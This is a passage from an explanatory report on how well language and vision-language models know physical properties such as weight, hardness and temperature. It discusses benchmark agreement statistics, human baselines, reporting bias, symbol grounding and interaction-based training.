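| Ann answers yes | 38 | 12 |
| Ann answers no | 12 | 38 |

They agree on 76 of the 100 questions, so *p*ₒ is 0.76. Each answers "yes" half of the time, so by chance they would both answer "yes" on a quarter of the questions and both "no" on another quarter, which makes *p*ₑ 0.5. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.52, the value that Li and colleagues report for hardness.

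Kappa measures agreement, but with some assumptions one can estimate accuracy from it. If Ann and Ben are each right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.76

The solution above one half is *a* ≈ 0.86, so we would expect a kappa of 0.52 from two people who are each right about 86% of the time. The same calculation gives about 92% for a kappa of 0.7. The average of 92%, 92% and 86% for mass, temperature and hardness is 90%, which is reasonably close to the 88% estimated from CLIP's score.

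The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful for hardness, because people may share wrong beliefs. If Ann and Ben both think that pearls are harder than glass, they agree on that item and are both wrong. Shared mistakes like this would put their accuracy below 86%. It can't be much higher, either. Whenever two people give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 24 questions out of 100, they make at least 24 mistakes between them. Their average accuracy can therefore be at most 88%. (Kappa compares two people at a time. Li and colleagues had three volunteers and don't explain how they combined the pairs.)

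PerceptualQA's kappa of 0.69 looks much better than 0.52, but the students probably agreed about as often as VEC's volunteers did on hardness. With four options, two people who guess agree only about 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.69 corresponds to agreement on

0.25 + 0.69 × 0.75 ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the questions. The kappa is higher because agreement by luck is less likely with more options. If the students' mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, this level of agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 87%, very close to the 86% they actually scored.

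### How much of a score is luck

A score on a sample of questions would have been a little different with another sample. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a score *p* on *n* independent questions is

SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ]

The standard error of a 90% score on 100 questions is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value, so a person who gets 90 out of 100 could easily have a true accuracy of 85% or 95%.

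VEC's 18.5-point gap is too large to explain this way. It is an average over three sets of 100 items, with a standard error of only about 3 points, which puts the true gap between 12 and 25 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the same few objects recur across the items, but CLIP would still almost certainly have been behind.

The human score for touch in PerceptualQA is much less certain. The students answered 25 touch questions twice, and their 88% is 44 correct answers out of 50. The standard error is 4.6 points if all 50 answers are independent, and 6.5 points if the two answers to a question are always both right or both wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two-point lead over people is less than half of either figure. People and the model would each have to answer about 1,700 questions to distinguish a two-point lead near 90% from luck if they answered different questions, and fewer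 if they answered the same ones.

The choice of people is another source of error, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it. Someone who cooks every day or works with stone might do noticeably better than a student on some questions. Suppose people's true accuracy on VEC typically differs from the average by 5 points. The average of three volunteers would then be off by about 3 points (5/√3), even if each answered thousands of items. Three volunteers are enough to show that people do much better than CLIP, but too few to show how much people differ from one another.

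### What instruments measure and what people feel

The correct answers to VEC's questions on embodied concepts come from measurements, although people are thought to learn these concepts through their bodies. For some questions, what people feel differs from what instruments measure.

Hardness is the clearest case of a mismatch between what people can feel and what a test measures. Li and colleagues justify the hardness set by pointing out that people can feel hardness with their fingers, but they base the answers on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by how well they resist scratching. When people squeeze something, they feel how far it gives. A rubber ball gives under the thumb and a stick of chalk doesn't, although chalk is much easier to scratch. Gypsum is at 2 on the Mohs scale and quartz at 7, but a block of either feels completely rigid under a fingertip. A fingernail can tell them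 apart because it scratches only gypsum, but it can't distinguish two minerals that are both harder than the nail. This mismatch may be why the volunteers agreed least on hardness, though faulty items or unfamiliar minerals could have had the same effect.

With temperature, the skin can be wrong about which of two things is colder, as it is with metal and wood in the same room. A standard formula from physics gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. When skin at temperature *T*ₛ touches a thick object at temperature *T*ₒ, the surface between them quickly settles near

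*T* = (*e*ₛ*T*ₛ + *e*ₒ*T*ₒ) / (*e*ₛ + *e*ₒ)

where *e* (the thermal effusivity) measures how readily a material takes up or gives off heat at its surface. If skin has a value of 1, oak has roughly 0.4 and stainless steel 6.5. With skin at 33 °C and the room at 20 °C, the surface of the skin settles at about 29 °C on oak and 22 °C on steel. The formula ignores the warming effect of blood flow, but it shows how two objects at the same temperature can feel very different.

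People can also misjudge weight when they lift objects by hand. In the size–weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, even to people who know that the objects weigh the same.

A wooden spoon and a metal spoon from the same drawer are the same temperature, but most people would say the metal one is colder after touching both. If a model also says the metal spoon is colder, its answer is wrong about temperature but right about how the spoons feel. The test question therefore has to specify whether it is about measured temperature or how cold the spoons feel.

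Wording matters for a similar reason in NewtPhys, where some questions appear in both technical and everyday terms. The technical version of one question refers to the object with the highest Young's modulus (an engineer's measure of stiffness), and the everyday version refers to the stiffest object. Someone who has never heard of Young's modulus could still answer the everyday version. Cavada and colleagues also rewrote some comparison questions for five levels of expertise, from a ten-year-old to a physicist, and 31 models generally did best with the wording for undergraduates. Wording would probably affect people even more, so a human score on the technical questions would partly measure who had studied physics.

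### The Weber–Fechner law and VEC's thresholds

People notice relative differences in weight more readily than absolute ones. You can easily feel the addition of 50 g to an empty cup, but probably not to a packed suitcase. Weber's law describes this by making the smallest difference that people notice, Δ*I*, a fixed fraction of the starting amount *I*:

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*

If *k* were 5%, for example, people would notice an extra 5 g on 100 g and an extra 50 g on 1 kg. Fechner assumed that each of these just noticeable steps feels equally large. Adding them up gives a logarithm,

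*S* = *c* ln(*I* / *I*₀)

where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I*₀ is the weakest stimulus people can detect, and *c* is a constant. Equal ratios then feel like equal differences, so going from 1 lb to 2 lb feels like about as large a change as going from 10 lb to 20 lb. This is an approximation, and it works less well for very weak and very strong stimuli.

A rule based on this law would require a minimum ratio between the two weights instead of the fixed gap of 1 lb that Li and colleagues chose. Their rule would exclude a comparison between the 0.026 lb Lego brick and a 1 lb object, although the object is 38 times as heavy. Requiring one object to be at least 1.5 times as heavy as the other would have allowed this pair and all of VEC's present ones. The fixed gap leaves out many comparisons between light objects that people would find very easy, so VEC can't show whether models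 also do well on them.

For temperature, Li and colleagues chose a minimum gap of 10 °C, which they describe as a loose threshold for what people can feel. People can feel that difference between two bowls of lukewarm water, but the list also includes frying oil and water vapour at 100 °C, which nobody compares by touch. A volunteer who answers correctly has probably relied on kitchen experience or on having read about boiling points, so at this end of the scale the human score measures knowledge about temperature more than the ability to feel it.

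### How well people estimate weight from a picture

The objects in VEC's mass set come from *image2mass* (2017), a study that also tested people. Standley, Sener and colleagues photographed, measured and weighed 56 household objects, then had four people estimate the weights from the pictures and the objects' length, width and height.

The participants had a lot of help. They practised on product pictures from Amazon, could use a ruler to visualise the measurements, could hold a one-pound weight for comparison, and learned the true weight after each estimate. Many wondered aloud what the objects were made of, as we would expect if they were estimating from size and material.

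The participants' estimates were about right on average for both light and heavy objects. For most objects, they did not consistently guess too high or too low. Standley and colleagues trained a neural network on about 150,000 Amazon products to do the same task by estimating an object's density and volume and multiplying them. They report that it compared favourably with the participants. The network was not a language model, and it did this six years before VEC's text-only models scored 50% when given only the names of the same objects.

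The result doesn't show that the network had learned more about weight than people have. Standley and colleagues advise taking the human estimates "with a grain of salt", because people rarely have to state a weight. They usually judge it without thinking when they pick something up. Buckingham and Goodale's experiment with fingertip forces suggests that someone might guess 300 g for a 400 g mug and still lift it with the right force. But practice and feedback probably made the participants' estimates better than those of someone who had received neither.

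The choice of measure also affects the comparison. Standley and colleagues plotted people's estimates against the true weights on a logarithmic scale, in line with the Weber–Fechner law, and calculated the squared correlation. Someone who always guesses exactly twice the true weight gets a perfect score, because the correlation ignores a constant factor. They also used the ratio that Yokomizo and colleagues later applied to Gemini, which would give the same person a score of 0.5. The correlation is better for testing whether people can judge relative weights, while the ratio is better for testing whether they can estimate the actual weights.

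None of this gives a human score for VEC's mass questions, which supply only the names of objects. For example, the official answer to a question about a "drill" depends on which drill Standley and colleagues weighed. This probably causes few wrong answers, because the weights being compared differ by more than 1 lb, but even someone who knew typical weights perfectly might not score 100%.

### Which standard suits which claim

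A claim that a model knows which of two objects is heavier should be tested against a scale. If the model's answer matches the scale, it is right even when most people disagree. Human scores are still useful for checking the questions, because items that most people get wrong may be faulty or too obscure.

The average of many people's ratings is the best standard for judging whether a model's ratings of words resemble people's. The average can hide real differences, though, for example between people who work with their hands and people who don't.

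A claim that a model is as good as a person calls for the accuracy of individuals, and here it matters how researchers combine the answers. Suppose that three volunteers are each right 86% of the time and make independent mistakes. The majority answer is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens with probability

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95

A model that scored 86% would match a typical volunteer but score 9 points below the vote. Yang and colleagues averaged single answers, so their 86% describes a typical student. Li and colleagues don't say whether they averaged their volunteers' scores or took a vote. If they took a vote, part of the 18.5-point gap comes from comparing one model with three people.

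Robots need different standards for different jobs. PhysObjects' labels suit a robot that has to understand a request for "the heavy one", because the person asking is also judging by eye. A robot that has to stay within its arm's weight limit needs a figure in kilograms. A robot that has to hand someone a spoon that won't feel cold needs information about how the spoon will feel as well as its temperature.

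## Why the gap arises and whether scale can close it

Researchers explain the models' failures in four main ways. Writers may leave out the relevant facts, words may lack meaning for a system that has never perceived what they refer to, the tests may miss knowledge that the models have, or the models may need to act on objects to learn about them. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different benefits from training a larger model on more text.

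### Writers leave out what everyone knows

Suppose a collection of text has 10,000 sentences about suitcases and 10,000 about refrigerators, with these invented word counts:

| Word in the sentence | Suitcase | Refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| "heavy" | 300 | 50 |
| "carried" | 900 | 10 |
| "movers" | 5 | 120 |

A system that goes by the word "heavy" will conclude that suitcases are heavier than refrigerators. People mention a suitcase's weight because it varies and somebody has to carry it, whereas every reader knows that refrigerators are heavy. Ten times as much text would give counts of 3,000 and 500, and the same wrong answer. This is because the count depends on

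(how often the thing is heavy) × (how often people say so when it is)

and more text does nothing to remove the second factor.

However, the words "carried" and "movers" are indirect evidence for the right answer. If reporting bias is the main problem, a system that relies on direct statements will stay wrong no matter how much text it is trained on, but a larger model may improve by using indirect evidence better.

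Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the distortion in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" was nearly four times as common as "breathed", and "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". They also compared the text with US accident statistics for 2006. Their figures work out at about 7,300 mentions of a plane crash for every actual crash, and fewer than three for every motorcycle crash. (The text was not limited to one country or year, so this is only a rough comparison.)

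Gordon and Van Durme also describe how obvious facts can appear in text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often do. Similarly, "I managed to lift the trunk on my own" would suggest that trunks can be hard to lift. But they think some basic knowledge never gets stated, such as the fact that you can't grab something that's out of reach, partly because people learn it through physical interaction before they can talk.

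Early neural language models made only limited use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi (*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, 2020) compared estimates from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with statistics on how often people do various things in a lifetime. The models' estimates were more accurate than raw word counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate overall. The models exaggerated rare events even more than the text did, and BERT's most probable verb after "The person is" was "killed".

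Colour has provided the clearest test of whether model size helps. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had online workers rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. They also counted colour words in Google's collection of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour before an object's name in 20% of mentions if the object could be any colour, like a car, but in only 6% if it has one typical colour, like a carrot.

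For objects with one typical colour, the colour that most often precedes the object's name in text was the right answer 43.9% of the time. The best language model that Paik and colleagues tested was right 42.9% of the time, and the models' answers were closer to the colour frequencies in text than to people's ratings. Models also trained on images did better but still showed some of this bias.

The text-only models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same objects. The models completed sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", either with no examples or after five completed ones. The table gives their accuracy in percent on objects with one typical colour. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are estimates.

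| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The largest models scored nearly twice as high as the word counts, and their remaining errors may not all be real errors. Liu and colleagues describe ten of the largest PaLM model's mistakes and consider only one clear-cut (it answered that picnic baskets are red). Across all the objects, the answers of the smaller GPT-3 models correlated more strongly with the word counts than with people's ratings, while the reverse was true for the largest GPT-3 model.

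Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have done better because they remembered longer passages. The counts cover only colours that come just before the object's name, so they would miss "bananas are yellow" in a picture book. They also come from books that may differ from the models' training data. But however the models learned the colours, they learned them from text, so the text must have contained enough information.

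This makes it doubtful that reporting bias puts a hard limit on what models can learn about weight from text. The improvement on colour may not carry over fully, because colour has few possible answers and writers often mention it. But later results on touch also cast doubt on a hard limit. Larger Llama models did much better in Yang and colleagues' test, and GPT-4.1 got most of Xu's weight comparisons right. OPT's mass score did not improve with model size, but that may only reflect the scoring method.

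### Words without experience

A different objection is that text would be inadequate even if writers stated every obvious fact. A dictionary may define "heavy" as "having great weight" and "weight" as "how heavy something is". Someone who understood none of these words could follow the definitions forever without learning what it's like to lift something heavy.

This is one form of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He returns to it in *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), a dialogue with GPT-4. Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. If you have felt heavy things and seen iron, a definition can teach you what an anvil is. But indirect grounding depends on direct grounding, because the words in the definition must get their meaning from somewhere. Harnad concludes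 that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, though he admits he is surprised by how much it can do.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the related argument in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, even in principle. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its user intends to communicate. They imagined an octopus that picks up a great deal of human language underwater but has no experience of life on land.

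If these arguments are right, a larger text-only model will never acquire meaning in this sense, but they don't predict how well it will answer questions. A system could learn to produce the text "The toaster is heavier" at the right moment without grounding. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90% on touch questions doesn't refute the arguments, and OPT's 50% on mass doesn't support them much.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) replies that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether meaning needs grounding at all. On one view, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role in thought and inference. For example, we understand "the first baby born on 1 July 2037" even though it doesn't yet refer to anyone. Pavlick also cites research in which no observable feature seemed to change children's beliefs about what makes an animal a raccoon. This view seems less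 convincing for "heavy" than for "raccoon", because a thing that never weighed much under any circumstances wouldn't be heavy.

Another reply is that most people learn many words from others. Few of Pavlick's readers met the author's grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but her name refers to her when they use it, because they learned it from someone who knew her. Similarly, a language model learns the word "soft" from people who have felt soft things. This is a good argument that a model's words can refer to things. But a reader who has learned Jean Pavlick's name doesn't know how tall she was, and a model could likewise use "heavy" to refer to heaviness without knowing which objects are heavy.

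The reply most directly relevant to tests is that if a model has learned from text how concepts relate to each other, a few examples might be enough to connect all of them to the world. In the same way, someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Pavlick describes an experiment in which large models received examples of words paired with colours, mostly reds and pinks, and then had to name very different colours, such as navy. The largest models did much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

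Weight should be easier to connect in this way than colour. If a model has put objects in the right order by weight but doesn't know which end is heavy, one clear example would be enough to show it. Examples would not help if the order itself was wrong.

Pavlick also points out that a gap between text-only models and people can't show that missing grounding is the cause, because people differ from models in many other ways. A fair test would compare two models that learned from the same language, only one of which also had grounding. An attempt at this with cooking videos found no difference, but Pavlick doesn't count it as evidence against grounding because the language was very limited and the training method may have been poor. Li and colleagues also attempted this by training models on the same captions with and without photos, but differences in scoring make the result uncertain. In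 Yang and colleagues' pairs of newer models, vision added only 2.32 points.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth are a useful comparison because they have learned about the visible world without seeing it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 of them cards with animals' names in Braille and had them sort 30 animals into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table gives the correlations between their groupings and those of 20 sighted people, based on which pairs of animals tended to end up together.

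| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remembering sighted people's descriptions. If they had mostly relied on descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted participants found easiest to put into words, and worst on shape, which sighted participants found hardest. The blind participants grouped bats with mammals for texture but with birds for shape, as they would if they were inferring. Inference works much less well for colour, because animals of the same kind can differ in colour, as crows and swans do.

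Reporting bias could also explain part of the colour result, since people have a word for the colour of elephants but seldom need to mention it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Large language models do much better on typical colours than this might suggest, but they are also trained on far more language than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime.

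On average, blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size in nearly the same order. But individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted group's ranking only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for individual sighted participants. People seem to learn the general pattern from language and inference more reliably than the details.

This is good evidence that a person can learn a lot about appearance without sight, but weaker evidence about what a text-only model can learn about weight, because blind people still have touch. They have stroked fur and held feathers, and they know from their own bodies what "big" and "heavy" mean, even if they have never been near an elephant. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* compares early-blind and sighted people's ratings of words on six senses and reports that touch makes up for some of the missing vision.

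Blind people's knowledge also seems closest to that of sighted people for things they handle. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants were asked to convey words without speaking. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the two groups didn't differ for objects that people do handle, such as toasters and wooden spoons. Someone who had never felt weight, warmth or pressure would be a closer human comparison for a language model.

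### Knowledge that a test fails to draw out

A model, like a person, can know the answer to a question and still get it wrong by misreading the question. Pavlick uses the linguists' distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a task). If poor tests cause most of the gap, scores should rise sharply after a change that adds no information about the objects.

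When Liu and colleagues gave the largest PaLM model five solved examples, its accuracy on objects with one typical colour rose from 53.0% to 80.8%. Even if all five examples had named test objects, they could have revealed only five of the 198 answers, or 2.5 points, so the model must already have had most of the information it needed for the other 25 points. The smallest GPT-3 model gained nothing from the examples, probably because it had little knowledge for them to draw out.

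The method of reading a model's answer can matter just as much. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) showed VLMs simulated videos and asked simple questions about them, such as an object's shape or the direction in which a ball was rolling. In one version, the model wrote its answer freely. In another, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. In a third, they compared these probabilities after the model had described the video. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four kinds of question.

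| Model | Free answer | Answer probabilities | Description, then probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 83.7 | 99.7 | 80.4 |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion parameters | 66.9 | 74.8 | 66.4 |

On the direction of the ball, Qwen scored 52.5% when it answered freely and 99.4% when its probabilities were used. It could evidently tell which way the ball was going but often failed to write it. No method was best for all three models, so a researcher who uses only one will underestimate some of them. VEC used sentence probabilities for OPT, but a direct question might well have done better.

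The choice of method made little difference when the models had to decide whether a video was physically possible, for example whether a ball would hang in mid-air. The largest models never exceeded 54% accuracy, while chance is 50% and people score about 80%. To find out whether the models' internal activity contained the information needed for the task, Ballout and colleagues trained small classifiers on it. A classifier trained on activity from the image-processing part of InternVL got 85.0% right. For all nine models, the classifiers did better with activity from the image-processing part than with activity from the language model that follows it. The researchers conclude that the language model can't make good use of what the image-processing part detects.

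That conclusion may be too strong. The classifiers were trained on thousands of labeled videos from the same 16 scenes they were tested on, while the models answered without any training on the task. A classifier could have learned that a ball above the floor at the end of one scene means "impossible" without learning anything general about gravity. On a second, more varied set of videos, the classifiers also did no better than chance, so those results gave no evidence that the models had knowledge a better question could elicit.

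Several earlier results fit the elicitation explanation well. GPT-4's score on stiffness rose from 8% to 74% when it had to choose among four objects instead of rating one, and a little fine-tuning on people's ratings greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's ratings of new words.

The results of Chlapanis and colleagues are harder to explain this way. The best models rated words much as people do, but even they resembled people far less when listing properties. Changing the framing of the prompt or the number of properties to list didn't close the gap. The models' lists also resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. So a model can report information when asked directly but not use it as people do in other tasks, and size alone doesn't seem to change that.

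### Learning by trial and error

Children learn a lot about objects by stacking, dropping and pushing them. If a model needs this kind of experience, more text or pictures will bring limited gains, and practice with objects should help it with new tasks as well as the ones it practised.

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this with simulated towers of two to four cubes. They used Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters, and trained separate copies on four tasks:

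- judging whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable
- moving the top block sideways to make the tower more stable
- moving a block on the floor sideways until it is in line with the tower
- moving a block on the floor sideways and up, onto the tower

The physics behind the first two tasks is very simple. If the cubes are uniform and have width *w*, and the top one sits a distance *x* off-centre on an otherwise straight tower, it stays up as long as

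|*x*| < *w*/2

because its centre of mass is then above the block below. The best correction is to move it by −*x*. A model that can estimate *x* therefore has what it needs for both tasks.

One group of models learned by trial and error. For each of 10,000 images, the model produced 16 answers, and the simulator scored them. If *d* is the distance between the block's final position and the ideal one, the reward for the tasks that involve moving a block was mainly

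20e^(−*d*²) if the tower was stable, and 2e^(−*d*²) − 2 if it was not

so a perfect move earned 20. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more probable. The other group learned from examples of the best answer and never tried anything out.

Both groups mastered the tasks they trained on. On judging stability, the model trained by trial and error reached 94.3% and the model trained on examples reached 96.9%. The table shows average rewards out of 20 for some of the other combinations.

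| Trained to | Tested on | Trial and error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Move the top block | Moving a floor block sideways | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Move a floor block sideways | Moving the top block | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Move a floor block sideways and up | The same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Move a floor block sideways and up | Moving a floor block sideways | 5.4 | 19.3 |
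| Judge stability | Moving the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 |

The most striking failure to generalize is between the top-block and floor-block tasks. Both require a single number for a sideways move, and they differ mainly in that the floor block is further away. Models that were perfect at one task scored about zero on the other, whichever way they had learned.

One of the low scores is partly due to answer format. The model trained by trial and error to move a block sideways and up kept giving two numbers when the new task asked for one. Counting only its valid answers, its reward was 12.8 instead of 5.4. The researchers also found a little transfer between judging stability and moving the top block. On 100 photos of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability got 60% right if they had learned by trial and error and 59% if they had learned from examples. Both scores were below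 the human average.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could read both the tower's stability and the top block's offset from the model's internal activity, even before any training. The researchers point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to reveal whether a tower is stable. The activity may therefore reflect little more than the picture itself, rather than an understanding of the towers that the model failed to use. The team found better evidence of transferable learning in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL. After learning to move the top block, it needed fewer training steps to learn to judge stability than a fresh copy did.

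A larger version of Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion parameters, did no better. When trained by trial and error, it showed no meaningful transfer to any other task, though training on examples produced some transfer from moving the top block to judging stability. Training the older model for nearly five times as long made it specialise more.

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of practice doesn't produce a general understanding of towers, but much weaker evidence against the idea that models need to interact with objects. In the main experiment, the model made one move and received a score, but never saw the tower fall. Another version first showed the model the results of two earlier moves, which it had not chosen, and that didn't transfer either. A child who builds a tower sees and feels what happens, tries again, and plays with many other things. The models could not feel anything,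 and weight made no difference to the answers, so the experiment can't show whether handling objects would teach a model which ones are heavy.

Robot training had mixed effects on how well mass could be read from Xu's models, even though robots handle real objects. The robot recordings probably contain few cases in which weight changes how the robot should move, so they don't test the explanation well either.

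### What more text could fix, and what needs a sensor

The table matches some of the failures with the explanation that fits best and with a likely remedy.

| Failure | Best explanation | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT's 50% on mass at every size | Poor elicitation | Scoring that cancels a preference for one adjective |
| Small models' mistakes about how familiar things feel | Reporting bias | Larger models and more text |
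| GPT-4o-mini's poor ratings of touch | Poor elicitation | Example ratings |
| Models' unusual choices when listing properties | Unclear | Unclear, since larger models do no better |
| Chance-level answers about opaque bottles | Missing sensory information | A scale or touch sensor |
| Robot models' failure to lift full cartons differently | Probably missing interaction | Practice with loads that require different movements |

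Some failures fit none of the four explanations. Models that can't work out what the digit 3 looks like when cut in half probably need to reason in steps or make a drawing. Poor scores on everyday physics in languages such as Ekpeye probably come from a shortage of text in those languages. More text would therefore help in those languages, though more English text would add little in English.

More text helps most with facts about kinds of things, such as how heavy a typical toaster is. Somebody has usually written something relevant, and larger models are better at learning it. The gains may be shrinking, since most of Llama's improvement on touch came before 70 billion parameters. But the best models already match people on such questions, so little of the gap remains.

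Facts about one particular object are different. Suppose a full milk carton and an empty one look exactly alike, and a model has to say which is which from a photo of one carton at a time. The photos are the same, so the model gives "full" the same probability, *p*, both times. It is right with probability *p* for the full carton and 1 − *p* for the empty one, which makes its average accuracy

½[*p* + (1 − *p*)] = ½

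whatever the value of *p*. A model a thousand times larger would also score 50%. The same applies to two identical pans, one of which has just come off the stove, and to two cushions with the same cover and different fillings.

A person could supply the missing information in place of the model's own sensor, by lifting the carton and typing "it's full" or by reading out the number on a kitchen scale. This would be enough for many purposes, but someone has to have checked that particular carton. A robot working alone would have to measure the weight itself.

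A sensor's readings also need a scale that the model can interpret. Zeng and colleagues' glove readings hardly helped with questions about a single object because they lacked such a scale. Text can supply one if the sensor reports in familiar units. A model that receives "1,050 g" for a one-litre milk carton can work out that the carton is probably full, because it has learned from text roughly how much milk weighs. It would need example readings from full and empty cartons before it could do the same with the glove's own units.
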